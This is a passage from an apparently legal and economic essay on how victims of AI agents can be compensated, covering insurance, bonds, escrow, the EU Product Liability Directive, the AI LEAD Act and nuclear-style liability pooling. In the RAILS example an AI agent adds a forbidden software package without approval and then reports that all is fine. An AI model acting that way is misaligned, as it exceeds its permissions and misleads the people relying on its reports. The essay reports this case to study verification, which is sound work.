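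If insurance were the only way to comply, insurers would in effect decide which AI systems anyone could use. Faure and Li therefore want the law to accept other guarantees, such as money set aside in advance or a mutual fund. Shipowners already run mutual funds for oil pollution, and members who share each other's losses have a reason to watch one another. The FAA also lets launch companies use reserves or escrow, although most buy insurance. When insurance is scarce, the launch rules lower the amount required. That keeps the industry running, but the government or victims can then bear more of the loss.

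The right amount of coverage depends on the harm an AI agent can do, which varies far more than the agent's price. A fixed minimum would be easy to check but could be far too low, like the $10,000 that the taxi companies in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* carried. An estimate of maximum probable loss would fit each business better, but it would require an expert assessment that a small operator might not be able to afford. Regulators could instead set amounts by type of activity and require more for refrigeration near homes than for bookkeeping.

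Someone would also have to check that AI agents are insured. Police can stop an uninsured car, and the FAA can refuse a launch licence, but anyone can start an AI agent from a laptop without passing a similar checkpoint. The register that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run companies could also record insurance, but the contractor has no reason to check whether the operator can compensate third parties unless the law requires it.

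### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works by pooling many separate risks. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cold stores, each with a 1% chance a year of a leak that costs 1,000,000. It expects ten leaks a year and collects 10 million in fair premiums. If the leaks are independent, an insurer with 25 million would be unable to pay all its claims in about one year in fifty thousand.

Now suppose all 1,000 stores depend on the same AI model, and the only danger is a defect that makes every store leak at once. The chance is still 1% a year, so each store's fair premium is still 10,000. But the insurer now faces no claims in most years and 1 billion in claims in one year out of a hundred. With 25 million, it could pay only 25,000 per store. The insurer would itself be judgment-proof, so the neighbours would collect only slightly more than the 140,000 they would have received with no mandate.

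To pay in full, the insurer would need access to 1 billion that it would hardly ever use. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, this would cost 50,000 per store, which is five times the fair premium and more than the contractor's whole fee. Insurers can reduce this cost by passing part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and can pool the risk of an AI model failing with unrelated risks such as storms and earthquakes. Reinsurance helps less if much of the rest of the economy also relies on the same few models.

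In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expected many firms to build AI agents on a small number of models. An executive at Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, told Reuters that parts of the insurance industry were discussing exclusions for events in which a single model causes losses at many organizations. A mandate that allowed such exclusions would leave victims without cover in the events that harmed the most people, but banning the exclusions might lead insurers to raise their prices sharply or leave the market.

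The wording of a policy's limit also matters. Some policies set a maximum for each accident and others for the whole year. If a contractor insured 1,000 stores under one policy with a limit of 5 million per accident, a court might have to decide whether one defective update was one accident or a thousand. If it was one, the neighbours of each store would share 5,000 on average. The launch rules avoid part of this problem by requiring a separate limit for each occurrence, but a defective update can cause a thousand failures at once, and rockets are not launched in those numbers.

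One response is to insure the developer of the shared model directly. A developer whose model runs 1,000 cold stores can test it once for all of them, and an insurer can learn more by studying that developer than by inspecting each store. Trout's plan for a specialised insurer is appealing partly for this reason. The insurer would pay the neighbours only if they had a claim against the developer, and they may have none if the model is general-purpose. Weil and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms from AI and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

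They also accept that some disasters would be too large to insure. For those, they would expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's loss, so that a developer could be made to pay for taking a dangerous risk when the actual harm was small enough to cover. That would give a solvent developer a reason to take care before a catastrophe, but would not compensate victims afterwards. Governments have sometimes filled that gap with public money, as with space launches and nuclear accidents.

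## Bonds and escrow for AI agents

Insurance protects the neighbours only if an insurer will cover the operator, and in 2026 many insurers were excluding AI from their policies. An alternative is a bond, which is money, or a guarantee of money, that a firm has to provide before it starts a risky activity. The timing matters because the firm may not have the money afterwards. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), the restructuring lawyer Kelli Norfleet says that in a bankruptcy there often isn't much left by the time anyone considers the environmental costs.

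### How a bond works

To get a permit, an oil and gas operator in Texas must give the state cash, a bond or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. McFarland, who writes about Texas oil and gas law, explains that this security guarantees that the operator will plug its wells, sealing them so that they do not leak into groundwater or the air. If the operator goes out of business first, the state can use the security to help pay for the plugging.

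In escrow, a neutral party may hold a buyer's payment for an online job until the buyer accepts the work. The seller may also have to put up a stake, a deposit that it forfeits if the work fails.

| | Texas well bond | Escrow for an online job | Bond for the cold store's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the money? | The well's operator | The buyer, and sometimes the seller | The cold store's operator |
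| Who holds or guarantees it? | The state, a bank or a bond company | A neutral party or a program | A regulator, a bank or a bond company |
| What triggers payment? | The operator fails to plug a well | The buyer accepts or rejects the work | A leak harms the neighbours |
| Who may claim? | The state | The buyer and the seller | Anyone the leak harms |
| When does it end? | When the operator has plugged its wells or a new operator has taken them over | When the job is settled | When the store has closed and the time for claims has passed |

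For third parties, the most important question is who may claim the money. Escrow and stakes in marketplaces for AI agents usually protect only the two sides of the deal. If the contractor's AI agent staked 40,000 and the operator received it after a leak, the operator would get only what it could already claim under the cap. The neighbours would still collect 140,000. The stake would help them only if the contractor would otherwise have failed to pay.

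Some systems destroy a forfeited stake, as the Ethereum blockchain does when the computers that run it break certain rules. This can deter misconduct, but it doesn't compensate anyone harmed by it.

The people who write a bond can include outsiders as beneficiaries. Zwiener's *H.B. No. 3044*, a Texas bill, describes a prepaid policy for plugging a well that names the state as the policy's owner and contingent beneficiary, even though the state does not run the well. A bond for the cold store could also name "anyone harmed by a leak".

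### Cash deposits and surety bonds

A cash deposit of 1,000,000 would cover the neighbours' whole loss. If the operator pays 5% a year more for that money than the deposit earns, it costs the operator 50,000 a year, which is more than the 40,000 contract. The operator has only 100,000, so it would have to borrow most of the deposit. A lender would charge extra for the risk that a leak would use up the money and leave the operator unable to repay.

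A smaller deposit could still encourage care, but it would cost more than the added care is worth. The operator buys the 8,000 precaution only if it has at least 800,000 to lose. Tying up that much costs 40,000 a year, while the precaution is worth only 2,000 a year to society.

If the operator deposited only its own 100,000, the bond would cost 5,000 a year and would not add to the money available. It could still protect the neighbours from other creditors. Under the cap, the neighbours collected nothing when a bank had first claim on everything the operator owned. If the 100,000 were in a bond that the bank could not touch, they would collect all of it.

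A cash bond also costs more the longer it stays in place. At 5% a year, a bond of 1,000,000 costs about 274 for two days. If an AI agent orders a spare part for 1,000 and the buyer can check it within a week, a full bond costs less than 1. Full cash bonds therefore suit small harms that people notice quickly. A leak at the cold store would be obvious at once, but it could happen on any day of the year, so the deposit would have to stay in place all year.

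With a surety bond, the operator pays a guarantor, called a surety, to promise the money instead. After a leak, the surety pays the neighbours 1,000,000, then tries to recover it from the operator. It can recover at most the operator's 100,000 and the 40,000 the operator can claim from the contractor. The surety bears the remaining 860,000, which the neighbours would otherwise have lost.

Leaving aside running costs, the surety would have to charge 17,200 a year without the precaution and 8,600 with it. The precaution would also reduce the operator's own expected loss by 1,000, saving the operator 9,600 in total, so it would be worth buying. As with insurance, this works only if the surety can see whether the operator has taken the precaution.

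Surety bonds have an advantage over insurance when the firm has substantial assets, because a surety can recover a claim from the firm, while an insurer normally cannot recover one from its policyholder. An operator with 900,000 and full insurance has no reason to buy the precaution if the insurer cannot see whether it has done so. With a surety bond, a leak would still cost the operator its 900,000, so it buys the precaution, which costs 8,000 and saves it 9,000 a year on average.

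Texas's law on licensed warehouses (*Tex. Agric. Code Section 14.031*) limits a surety's liability to the amount stated on the bond, and this amount does not accumulate from one licence period to the next. A 1,000,000 bond kept for five years would still provide 1,000,000 in total.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The clearest evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from Texas. The state began requiring bonds from some oil and gas operators in 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all operators from March 2002. *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*, a page from the bond seller SuretyBonds.com, lists bond amounts from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells the operator has.

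Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet. This was possible during the rule's first year because each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later month to delay compliance.

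Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the first year of the rule, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest firms had revenues of less than about $26,600 a year, so even a $25,000 bond was large for them.

The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less oil and gas once they needed a bond. In the three years before and after the rule's first year, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on their output. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of high-quality leases (rights to produce from a site) passed to other operators in the rule's first year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests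 that the costs of this production to society may have exceeded its benefits.

Firms leaving the industry together abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of rules that protect water fell by about 23%, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the drop came from small drillers. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

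An industry-wide change could have produced similar results, so Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. In that comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, while the findings on abandoned wells and departing firms held up. The evidence on blowouts is also weaker because Boomhower could not reliably match many of the records to particular firms.

The bonds were small compared with the possible harm. Boomhower roughly estimates that one abandoned well does $119,900 of damage, mainly through the risk to groundwater. A single $25,000 bond could cover several wells. The rule may have worked anyway because the companies that sold the bonds priced them according to each driller's finances and safety record. The drillers with the worst records left the market.

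Small producers objected to the cost. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax the rule argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. A defender of the rule in Oil and Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements* replied that a significant number of operators were getting bonds. Boomhower's results fit both statements, and some of the firms that left may have been careful but too small to afford bonds.

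The Texas rule also had advantages that a rule for AI agents might lack. Wells stay where they are, and the state can refuse to renew an operator's licence.

### Three designs for AI agents

Three papers from 2026 propose some form of deposit for AI agents. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI agent has done its job and what should happen to the money. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers when online platforms should have to let AI agents use their customers' accounts. Xu's plan for an economy of independent AI agents also relies on deposits.

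| Proposal | What is at stake? | Who decides fault? | Can outsiders claim? | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan | Collateral, from nothing up to full cover for the riskiest jobs | A panel of automated checks, with people for the riskiest jobs | The paper gives them no way to | Yes, on invented cases, but not the size of the collateral |
| Zhang and Xu | A bond or insurance for high-risk providers, with no amount given | The paper does not say who would rule on a claim | The paper does not say | Only in a simulation of certification, not of bonds |
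| Xu | Cryptocurrency, with larger stakes for AI agents with poor records | A program checks routine tasks, but the paper names nobody for accidents | Apparently, but with no procedure | No |

#### RAILS

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe a job in which an AI agent fixes a bug in a company's payment software. The fee is $1,500, and the agent's side puts up $500. The agent fixes the bug but adds an outside software package without the approval the contract requires. It then reports that everything is fine.

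Six checkers review the work. A language model approves the job based on the AI agent's report, but RAILS ignores this vote because the contract requires stronger evidence. An automated check finds the forbidden package. RAILS, which does not hold the money itself, instructs an escrow service or payment network to release $1,300 of the fee, keep back $200 for removing the package, and hold the $500 for a 24-hour appeal period.

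Only a party to the contract can appeal. If the new package later exposed the personal data of the company's customers, those customers would have no claim on the $500, and the AI agent's side would probably have gotten it back long before anyone noticed the exposure. RAILS also bases the collateral partly on the value at risk in the deal, such as the fee, and that value may be unrelated to the harm outsiders could suffer.

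Even if outsiders had a right to claim, the contracting parties could weaken their claims through the standard of proof as well as through a cap, because those parties choose how strong the evidence must be. In the bug-fix example, the fee depends on records from a tamper-resistant system, and a signed witness statement is not enough. If the operator and the contractor chose that standard for a leak, a neighbour's account would not count.

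De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the evidence rule on 180 invented cases. When the only evidence was the AI agent's own report, nine language models acting alone approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. With RAILS, none of it was approved. The rule guarantees this result by rejecting such reports, so it also holds back good work that comes with no better evidence. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated whether the collateral would cover the losses or whether the right party would forfeit it.

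#### Bonds for certified providers

Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, a platform could not turn away an AI agent with a safety certificate merely for being automated. The provider of a high-risk agent might first have to post a bond or buy insurance. Platforms, the government or independent auditors could certify agents. Zhang and Xu see advantages in auditors under public oversight, because a platform might use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors.

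This would create a checkpoint like the Texas licence, since a provider without a bond would lose its protected access. It would not apply to AI agents that work outside these platforms, such as the one running the cold store's refrigeration. Zhang and Xu recognise that AI agents can harm bystanders and recommend stricter standards where this is likely. However, a bond would compensate bystanders only if its terms let them claim.

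Zhang and Xu's simulation provides little evidence about whether bonds prevent accidents. In a scenario based on online shopping, certification produces gains of $3.73 billion a year from greater investment in AI agents and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate their theory and warn against reading the dollar figures as estimates.

#### Stakes in cryptocurrency

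In Xu's proposal, AI agents would trade through smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. If one agent hired another to do a calculation, the program would release the fee after checking a mathematical proof that the work was complete. Agents would also put up separate stakes to cover damage, and those with poor records would have to put up more.

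Xu's examples of damage include a delivery drone that injures bystanders, so the stakes are evidently meant to cover harm to outsiders too. But a program cannot detect a drone crash or a refrigerant leak by itself. It has to rely on someone to report the event, and Xu lists getting reliable reports from the physical world as a problem researchers still have to solve. The stake's value could also change. If the cryptocurrency lost half its value, a stake originally worth 1,000,000 would cover only half of the neighbours' loss.

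### When a bond does not pay

#### Disputes over the trigger

A bond pays quickly only if people can agree that its trigger has occurred. A leak from a cold store is easier to prove than a contractor's negligence. If the contractor posted a bond that paid for any leak from the refrigeration system, the neighbours could claim without reconstructing what the AI agent did. A bond that paid only for negligence would leave them no better off, because they lack the evidence to prove it.

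Even when a bond has a clear trigger, payment may depend on an official's cooperation. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) describes a rancher named Chesnutt who has shut off the power to a company's oil wells on her land because, she says, they break state production rules. The company says she is breaking the law. She says her complaints to the Railroad Commission have had no result. Only the state can claim on a Texas well bond, so a landowner in her position must first persuade the state to act.

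Disputes are also expensive for the operator that posted the bond. Each year of dispute over a 1,000,000 cash deposit would cost the operator another 50,000, even if it eventually won.

#### Harm that appears later

If a slow leak contaminated the soil and nobody found out for three years, the operator might already have closed the store and taken back its deposit. The Texas warehouse law allows for some delay by holding cash deposits for two years after the licence term ends. Holding a deposit of 1,000,000 for those two extra years would cost 100,000.

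A firm can also pass on a liability before it comes due. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) studied hundreds of thousands of transfers of American oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. After being transferred, wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them.

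The Texas Legislature's *Natural Resources Code* requires a new operator to have its own bond, letter of credit or cash deposit before it takes over responsibility for plugging a well. This rule is meant to prevent gaps in coverage. An AI contractor could create a similar gap by transferring its riskiest contracts to a new company, so a regulator would have to keep the first bond in force until the new company had posted its own.

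#### Bonds that are too small

In April 2026, Texas had a record of more than 11,000 orphan wells (unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business), even though it had required bonds from every operator for more than twenty years. This is consistent with Boomhower's finding that the rule reduced the number of wells firms abandoned when it took effect, but the required bonds are small. An operator with 500 wells can cover them all with one $250,000 bond, or $500 a well, while NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000.

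Other governments have also set bonds too low. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with well-plugging costs in 13 states and found the required amounts fell short of the average cost in 11. On federal land, bonds under the old rules would have covered about 6.5% of cleanup costs, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025) explains that the government had not adjusted the minimums for inflation since the 1950s and 1960s.

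Larger bonds meet resistance because they tie up money. *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick* (2025), given on behalf of New Mexico's oil and gas industry, calculated that an operator with ten wells would need $1.5 million in bonds if each well required its own. Emerick preferred one blanket bond for all of an operator's wells because it would leave the operator more working capital. But like a contractor's shared reserve, a blanket bond can run out if many claims come at once.

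Ho recommends varying bonds with features that affect plugging costs, such as a well's depth and its distance from groundwater. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the equipment and money it controls, which can change much faster than a well's features. If an update let the contractor's AI agent run ten cold stores instead of one, the possible harm could rise from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000, and a bond based on last year's contract would cover a tenth of that harm.

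## Laws that keep a solvent party answerable to victims

A bond has to be adjusted as the harm an AI agent could do changes, which can happen with a single update. Some laws avoid this problem by giving victims a claim against a firm that already has the money. In the cold-store example that firm is the contractor, which could pay the neighbours' 1,000,000. But the neighbours cannot prove that the contractor was negligent, and the cap limits what they can get from it through the operator to 40,000.

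A law can leave that cap in force between the two firms and still protect the neighbours. The operator could still claim no more than 40,000 from the contractor, but the neighbours would no longer depend on that claim. In work on penalties, Pommey favours charging whoever can pay, which is a reason to aim such laws at the contractor.

### Liability that no contract can limit

English law has long had a narrow rule like this. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a contract or notice to limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, the limit must be reasonable. The Act mainly helps victims who have a contract with the business or have seen its notice. A caterer who breaks a leg in the cold store through the operator's negligence can claim in full, despite a 5,000 cap in the storage contract. The neighbours do not need this protection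 because they agreed to nothing. The Act also leaves firms free to share the cost among themselves, as the Court of Appeal held in *Thompson v T Lohan*, so the contractor's cap would probably survive even if a leak injured someone.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets a much broader rule. It covers products put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit that liability towards the injured person, so an individual whose AI agent has accepted a cap can still claim in full.

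The ban on national limits matters when one AI model fails in thousands of places. The previous directive, from 1985, let countries cap what a manufacturer owed for injuries from identical products with the same defect. Germany set its cap at 85 million euros.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, give an example close to the cold store. An online service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature counts as part of the fridge, provided the fridge's manufacturer has agreed to the connection. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

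#### Easier proof

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. But once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as an AI agent's logs. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned.

Even if the company hands over everything, the case may be too technical for the victim to prove. If the victim then shows that a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, is likely, the court must presume it. The European Union's recitals list machine learning as one source of this difficulty and say that victims need not explain how an AI system works. These rules address the problem that stops the cold store's neighbours from suing the contractor, although the contractor could try to rebut each presumption.

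The contractor could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may often try this defence, because models can fail in ways that existing tests miss. Countries can decide whether to allow it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence and that Germany will keep it for most products.

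#### Losses the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, the loss of data they do not use for work, or damage to property that is not used exclusively for business. They cannot claim for purely financial losses, which excludes much of the harm AI agents do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any financial losses it causes.

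Suppose the contractor built the AI agent and a defect in it caused every leak. Homeowners suffer 600,000 of the neighbours' loss and businesses the other 400,000. The homeowners collect their 600,000 from the contractor. The businesses have to rely on the operator, which has 100,000 and its capped claim for 40,000. Together the neighbours collect 740,000, compared with 140,000 without the Directive.

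The change is still too small to prevent any leaks. A leak now costs the contractor 640,000, so the precaution would save the contractor 6,400 a year, which is less than its cost of 8,000. The precaution would also save the operator 1,000, but the combined saving is still below 8,000. The two firms would buy the precaution together only if homeowners suffered at least 660,000 of the loss.

#### Contracts between the liable companies

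A company that has compensated a victim can seek reimbursement from other liable companies under national law, which generally allows contracts to cap the amount. The Directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree never to seek reimbursement from that firm. Victims can still sue the small firm directly.

An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 terms can also move the loss back to a smaller company. If a homeowner won compensation from OpenAI for a defect in its model, OpenAI could try to recover the money from the customer that built the application. But if the customer could not pay, OpenAI would bear the loss and the homeowner would keep the compensation. OpenAI might avoid liability altogether by proving that the defect came from the customer's design or instructions.

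If every liable company is insolvent, the Directive offers victims little. It lets countries compensate them through special schemes, preferably without public money, but does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

#### Late national laws

The Directive works through national laws, and many countries were slow to pass them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the law covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from December 9. Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

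A directive binds governments, so victims generally cannot rely on it against a private company until their country has a law implementing it. AI agents released before December 9 will also mostly stay under the old rules.

### The AI LEAD Act

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would make developers of AI systems strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system.

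| | EU Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | Individuals | Individuals, and attorneys general on their behalf |
| Does purely financial loss count? | No | Yes |
| What happens to caps between businesses? | National law decides, and most stay in force | A developer cannot "unreasonably" limit its liability in a contract with a deployer |
| What if a liable firm is insolvent? | Other liable firms owe the full amount, and countries may set up compensation schemes | A deployer can owe what an insolvent developer would have owed |

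The ban on unreasonable limits would go further than the Directive because it could cancel a cap between two businesses. If the contractor had developed its AI agent and the operator counted as a deployer, a court might have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees was reasonable. The bill does not define "unreasonably". If the court refused to enforce the cap, the operator could recover the full 1,000,000 and pass it on to the neighbours.

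The rule on insolvent developers would help people harmed when a rich company uses a small developer's product. A court would have to release the deployer if the developer was part of the case and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. In the cold-store example the deployer is the poor firm, so the rule would not help the neighbours, who would need the strict claim against the contractor.

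BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill since it went to committee on the day of its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Making one wrongdoer pay for all

Victims may have claims against several firms, some of which cannot pay. Joint and several liability lets them collect their full damages from whichever firm has the money. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share.

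Suppose the neighbours can prove that both firms were careless, the contractor by failing to take the precaution and the operator by ignoring an alarm. A court puts 70% of the fault on the operator and 30% on the contractor. Leaving aside claims between the two firms, the neighbours collect the following amounts.

| Rule | Operator pays | Contractor pays | Neighbours collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
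| Joint and several liability | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The rule also affects how much care the contractor takes. If the precaution would clear the contractor of negligence, taking it saves the contractor 2% a year of what it would otherwise owe. The saving is 6,000 under several liability, which is less than the precaution costs, and 18,000 under joint and several liability.

Joint and several liability does not help the neighbours in the original example, because they cannot prove that the contractor was liable. It works better alongside rules that make liability easier to prove. The Product Liability Directive combines such rules with joint and several liability for all the companies liable for a defective product.

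The main objection to joint and several liability is that a firm with a small share of the blame can end up paying for everyone. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the court found Halliburton 3% at fault. If BP and Transocean had both gone bankrupt, a company in Halliburton's position could have owed far more than 3% of the damages. Most American states have restricted the rule since the 1980s. California, for example, still applies it to losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not to pain and suffering. The AI LEAD Act would make a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that each caused, which looks much like several liability.

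However, somebody has to bear the insolvent firm's share, and the contractor chose that firm, while the victims had no say. Joint and several liability would give the contractor's AI agent a reason to check the operator's finances or insist on insurance before agreeing to the contract.

### Making principals answer for their AI agents

One argument for making employers vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs is that employees seldom have enough money to pay for serious harm. An AI agent has no money, but vicarious liability does not cover AI agents. A legislature could extend it to them, so that a principal would owe whatever an employer would owe if a human employee had done the same thing.

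The contractor is the principal of the AI agent that runs the refrigeration. Under such a rule, the neighbours would have to show that the agent made a mistake a careful engineer would have avoided, but not that the contractor was careless in building, testing or supervising it. Courts would also need to decide whether a human engineer is the right comparison. An AI agent might react in milliseconds to a pressure change that no human would notice, so a human standard could excuse failures that a good AI system would avoid.

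The rule would do little for victims if the principal had no money. Employers are not normally liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, so a rich company could avoid liability by buying the work from a thinly funded firm that ran the AI agent itself.

#### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken the smaller step of ruling out one defense. Since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", under a law reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Air Canada had made a similar argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. A Canadian tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

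The law firm Baker Botts calls California's ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. The cold store's neighbours would still have to prove that the contractor was negligent. The law also does not change liability caps or require anyone to have enough money to pay damages.

#### Liability firebreaks

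When AI agents hire other AI agents, victims may not know which principal should answer to them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry that each AI agent in a long chain may pass on its instructions without considering whether they have become harmful. They propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an AI agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than for drafting an email.

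A promise to accept full liability is worth only what its maker can pay. In the earlier chain of contracts, the small contractor could pay only 15,000, so the neighbours would still collect 115,000 even if its AI agent accepted full liability for the subcontractor's work. A useful firebreak would have to include a check of the assets or insurance behind the promise. The law would also have to let victims enforce the promise, because the AI agent makes it to the party that hired it rather than to them.

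Having an AI agent stop and ask its principal is more useful when the principal would bear the loss. A company will think carefully before letting an agent delete the company's database. But the cold-store operator and the contractor together save 15,200 a year by agreeing to the cap, so an operator that understood the risk might still tell its agent to accept it.

### One insured party: the nuclear model

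Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, people harmed by a nuclear accident can generally claim only against the plant's operator, not against reactor makers or other suppliers. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator is liable even if it was not at fault, and it must keep insurance or other financial security. It can recover money from suppliers only in limited cases, such as when a contract expressly allows it.

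Victims therefore do not have to work out whose part failed, and a cap in a supplier's contract cannot reduce what they can claim. Insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers who each need cover for the same accident.

American law gets a similar result differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims can sue suppliers, but the operator's cover pays on behalf of anyone who is liable. Each large plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident's damage exceeds that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

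Channelling can leave victims worse off if the chosen party has too little money. TEPCO, the operator of Japan's Fukushima plant, had unlimited liability for the 2011 accident, but the law required it to hold only 120 billion yen of financial security. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, and TEPCO has needed government support to pay it. About 4,000 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because only TEPCO could be liable.

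The same thing could happen at the cold store if a law channelled all liability to the operator without requiring insurance. Neighbours who could have proved the contractor's negligence would then lose their claim against the only firm with enough money to compensate them.

Channelling also gives suppliers less reason to be careful. India tried to counter this with a 2010 law that let plant operators recover money from the suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there on those terms, and India's parliament replaced the law in December 2025.

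A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, but control over an AI agent is often divided. The operator of the cold store controls the building, the contractor controls the precaution, and an AI company may control the underlying model. Channelling liability to the contractor would put it on the firm that can both prevent a leak and pay for one. The law would also have to make insurance compulsory, because otherwise the contractor could move the work into a subsidiary with only 40,000.

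### Harm too large for one firm

An AI system might one day do more damage than even the richest developer could pay for. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggests that a virus released with an AI system's help could do more harm. Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", under which the other leading AI companies would pay whatever the company responsible could not.

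Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. The American agency that insures bank deposits similarly uses financial data to set each bank's contribution. Suppose an accident does 300 billion of damage and the company responsible can pay only 100 billion. Three rivals with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would cover the remaining 200 billion by paying 100 billion, 60 billion and 40 billion. If the chance of such an accident is 0.1% a year, the first rival's expected loss is 100 million a year, so it would gain from giving the other company a safety technique that made the accident less likely.

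The company that causes the accident still loses only 100 billion, so its own reason to take care does not change. The proposal depends on whether rivals can influence that company. Friedman suggests they could agree on joint safety commitments or insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do.

The nuclear industry's history gives this idea some support. American plant operators already shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and that year they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. But most of them served separate regions, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and Friedman describes them as racing one another. A formula based on computing power might also charge a large, careful company more than a small, reckless one. And a single catastrophe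 could bankrupt several companies at once.

#### A government indemnity

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government cover catastrophic risks from AI that no private insurer would accept. Developers would have to join the scheme and pay fees that rose with the risk they created. Because they would pay before any disaster, they could not avoid the cost by being too poor to pay afterwards.

Nobody has a claims record for such disasters, so the scheme would base the fees on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research.

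It is hard to keep the fees high enough to match the risk. For decades, the US government's flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and it owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby for lower fees.

#### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Under Gabriel Weil's proposal to expand punitive damages, developers would pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Suppose a developer has 100 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing 1 trillion of harm. Victims could not collect 900 billion of that, so the developer can ignore 90 million a year of expected harm.

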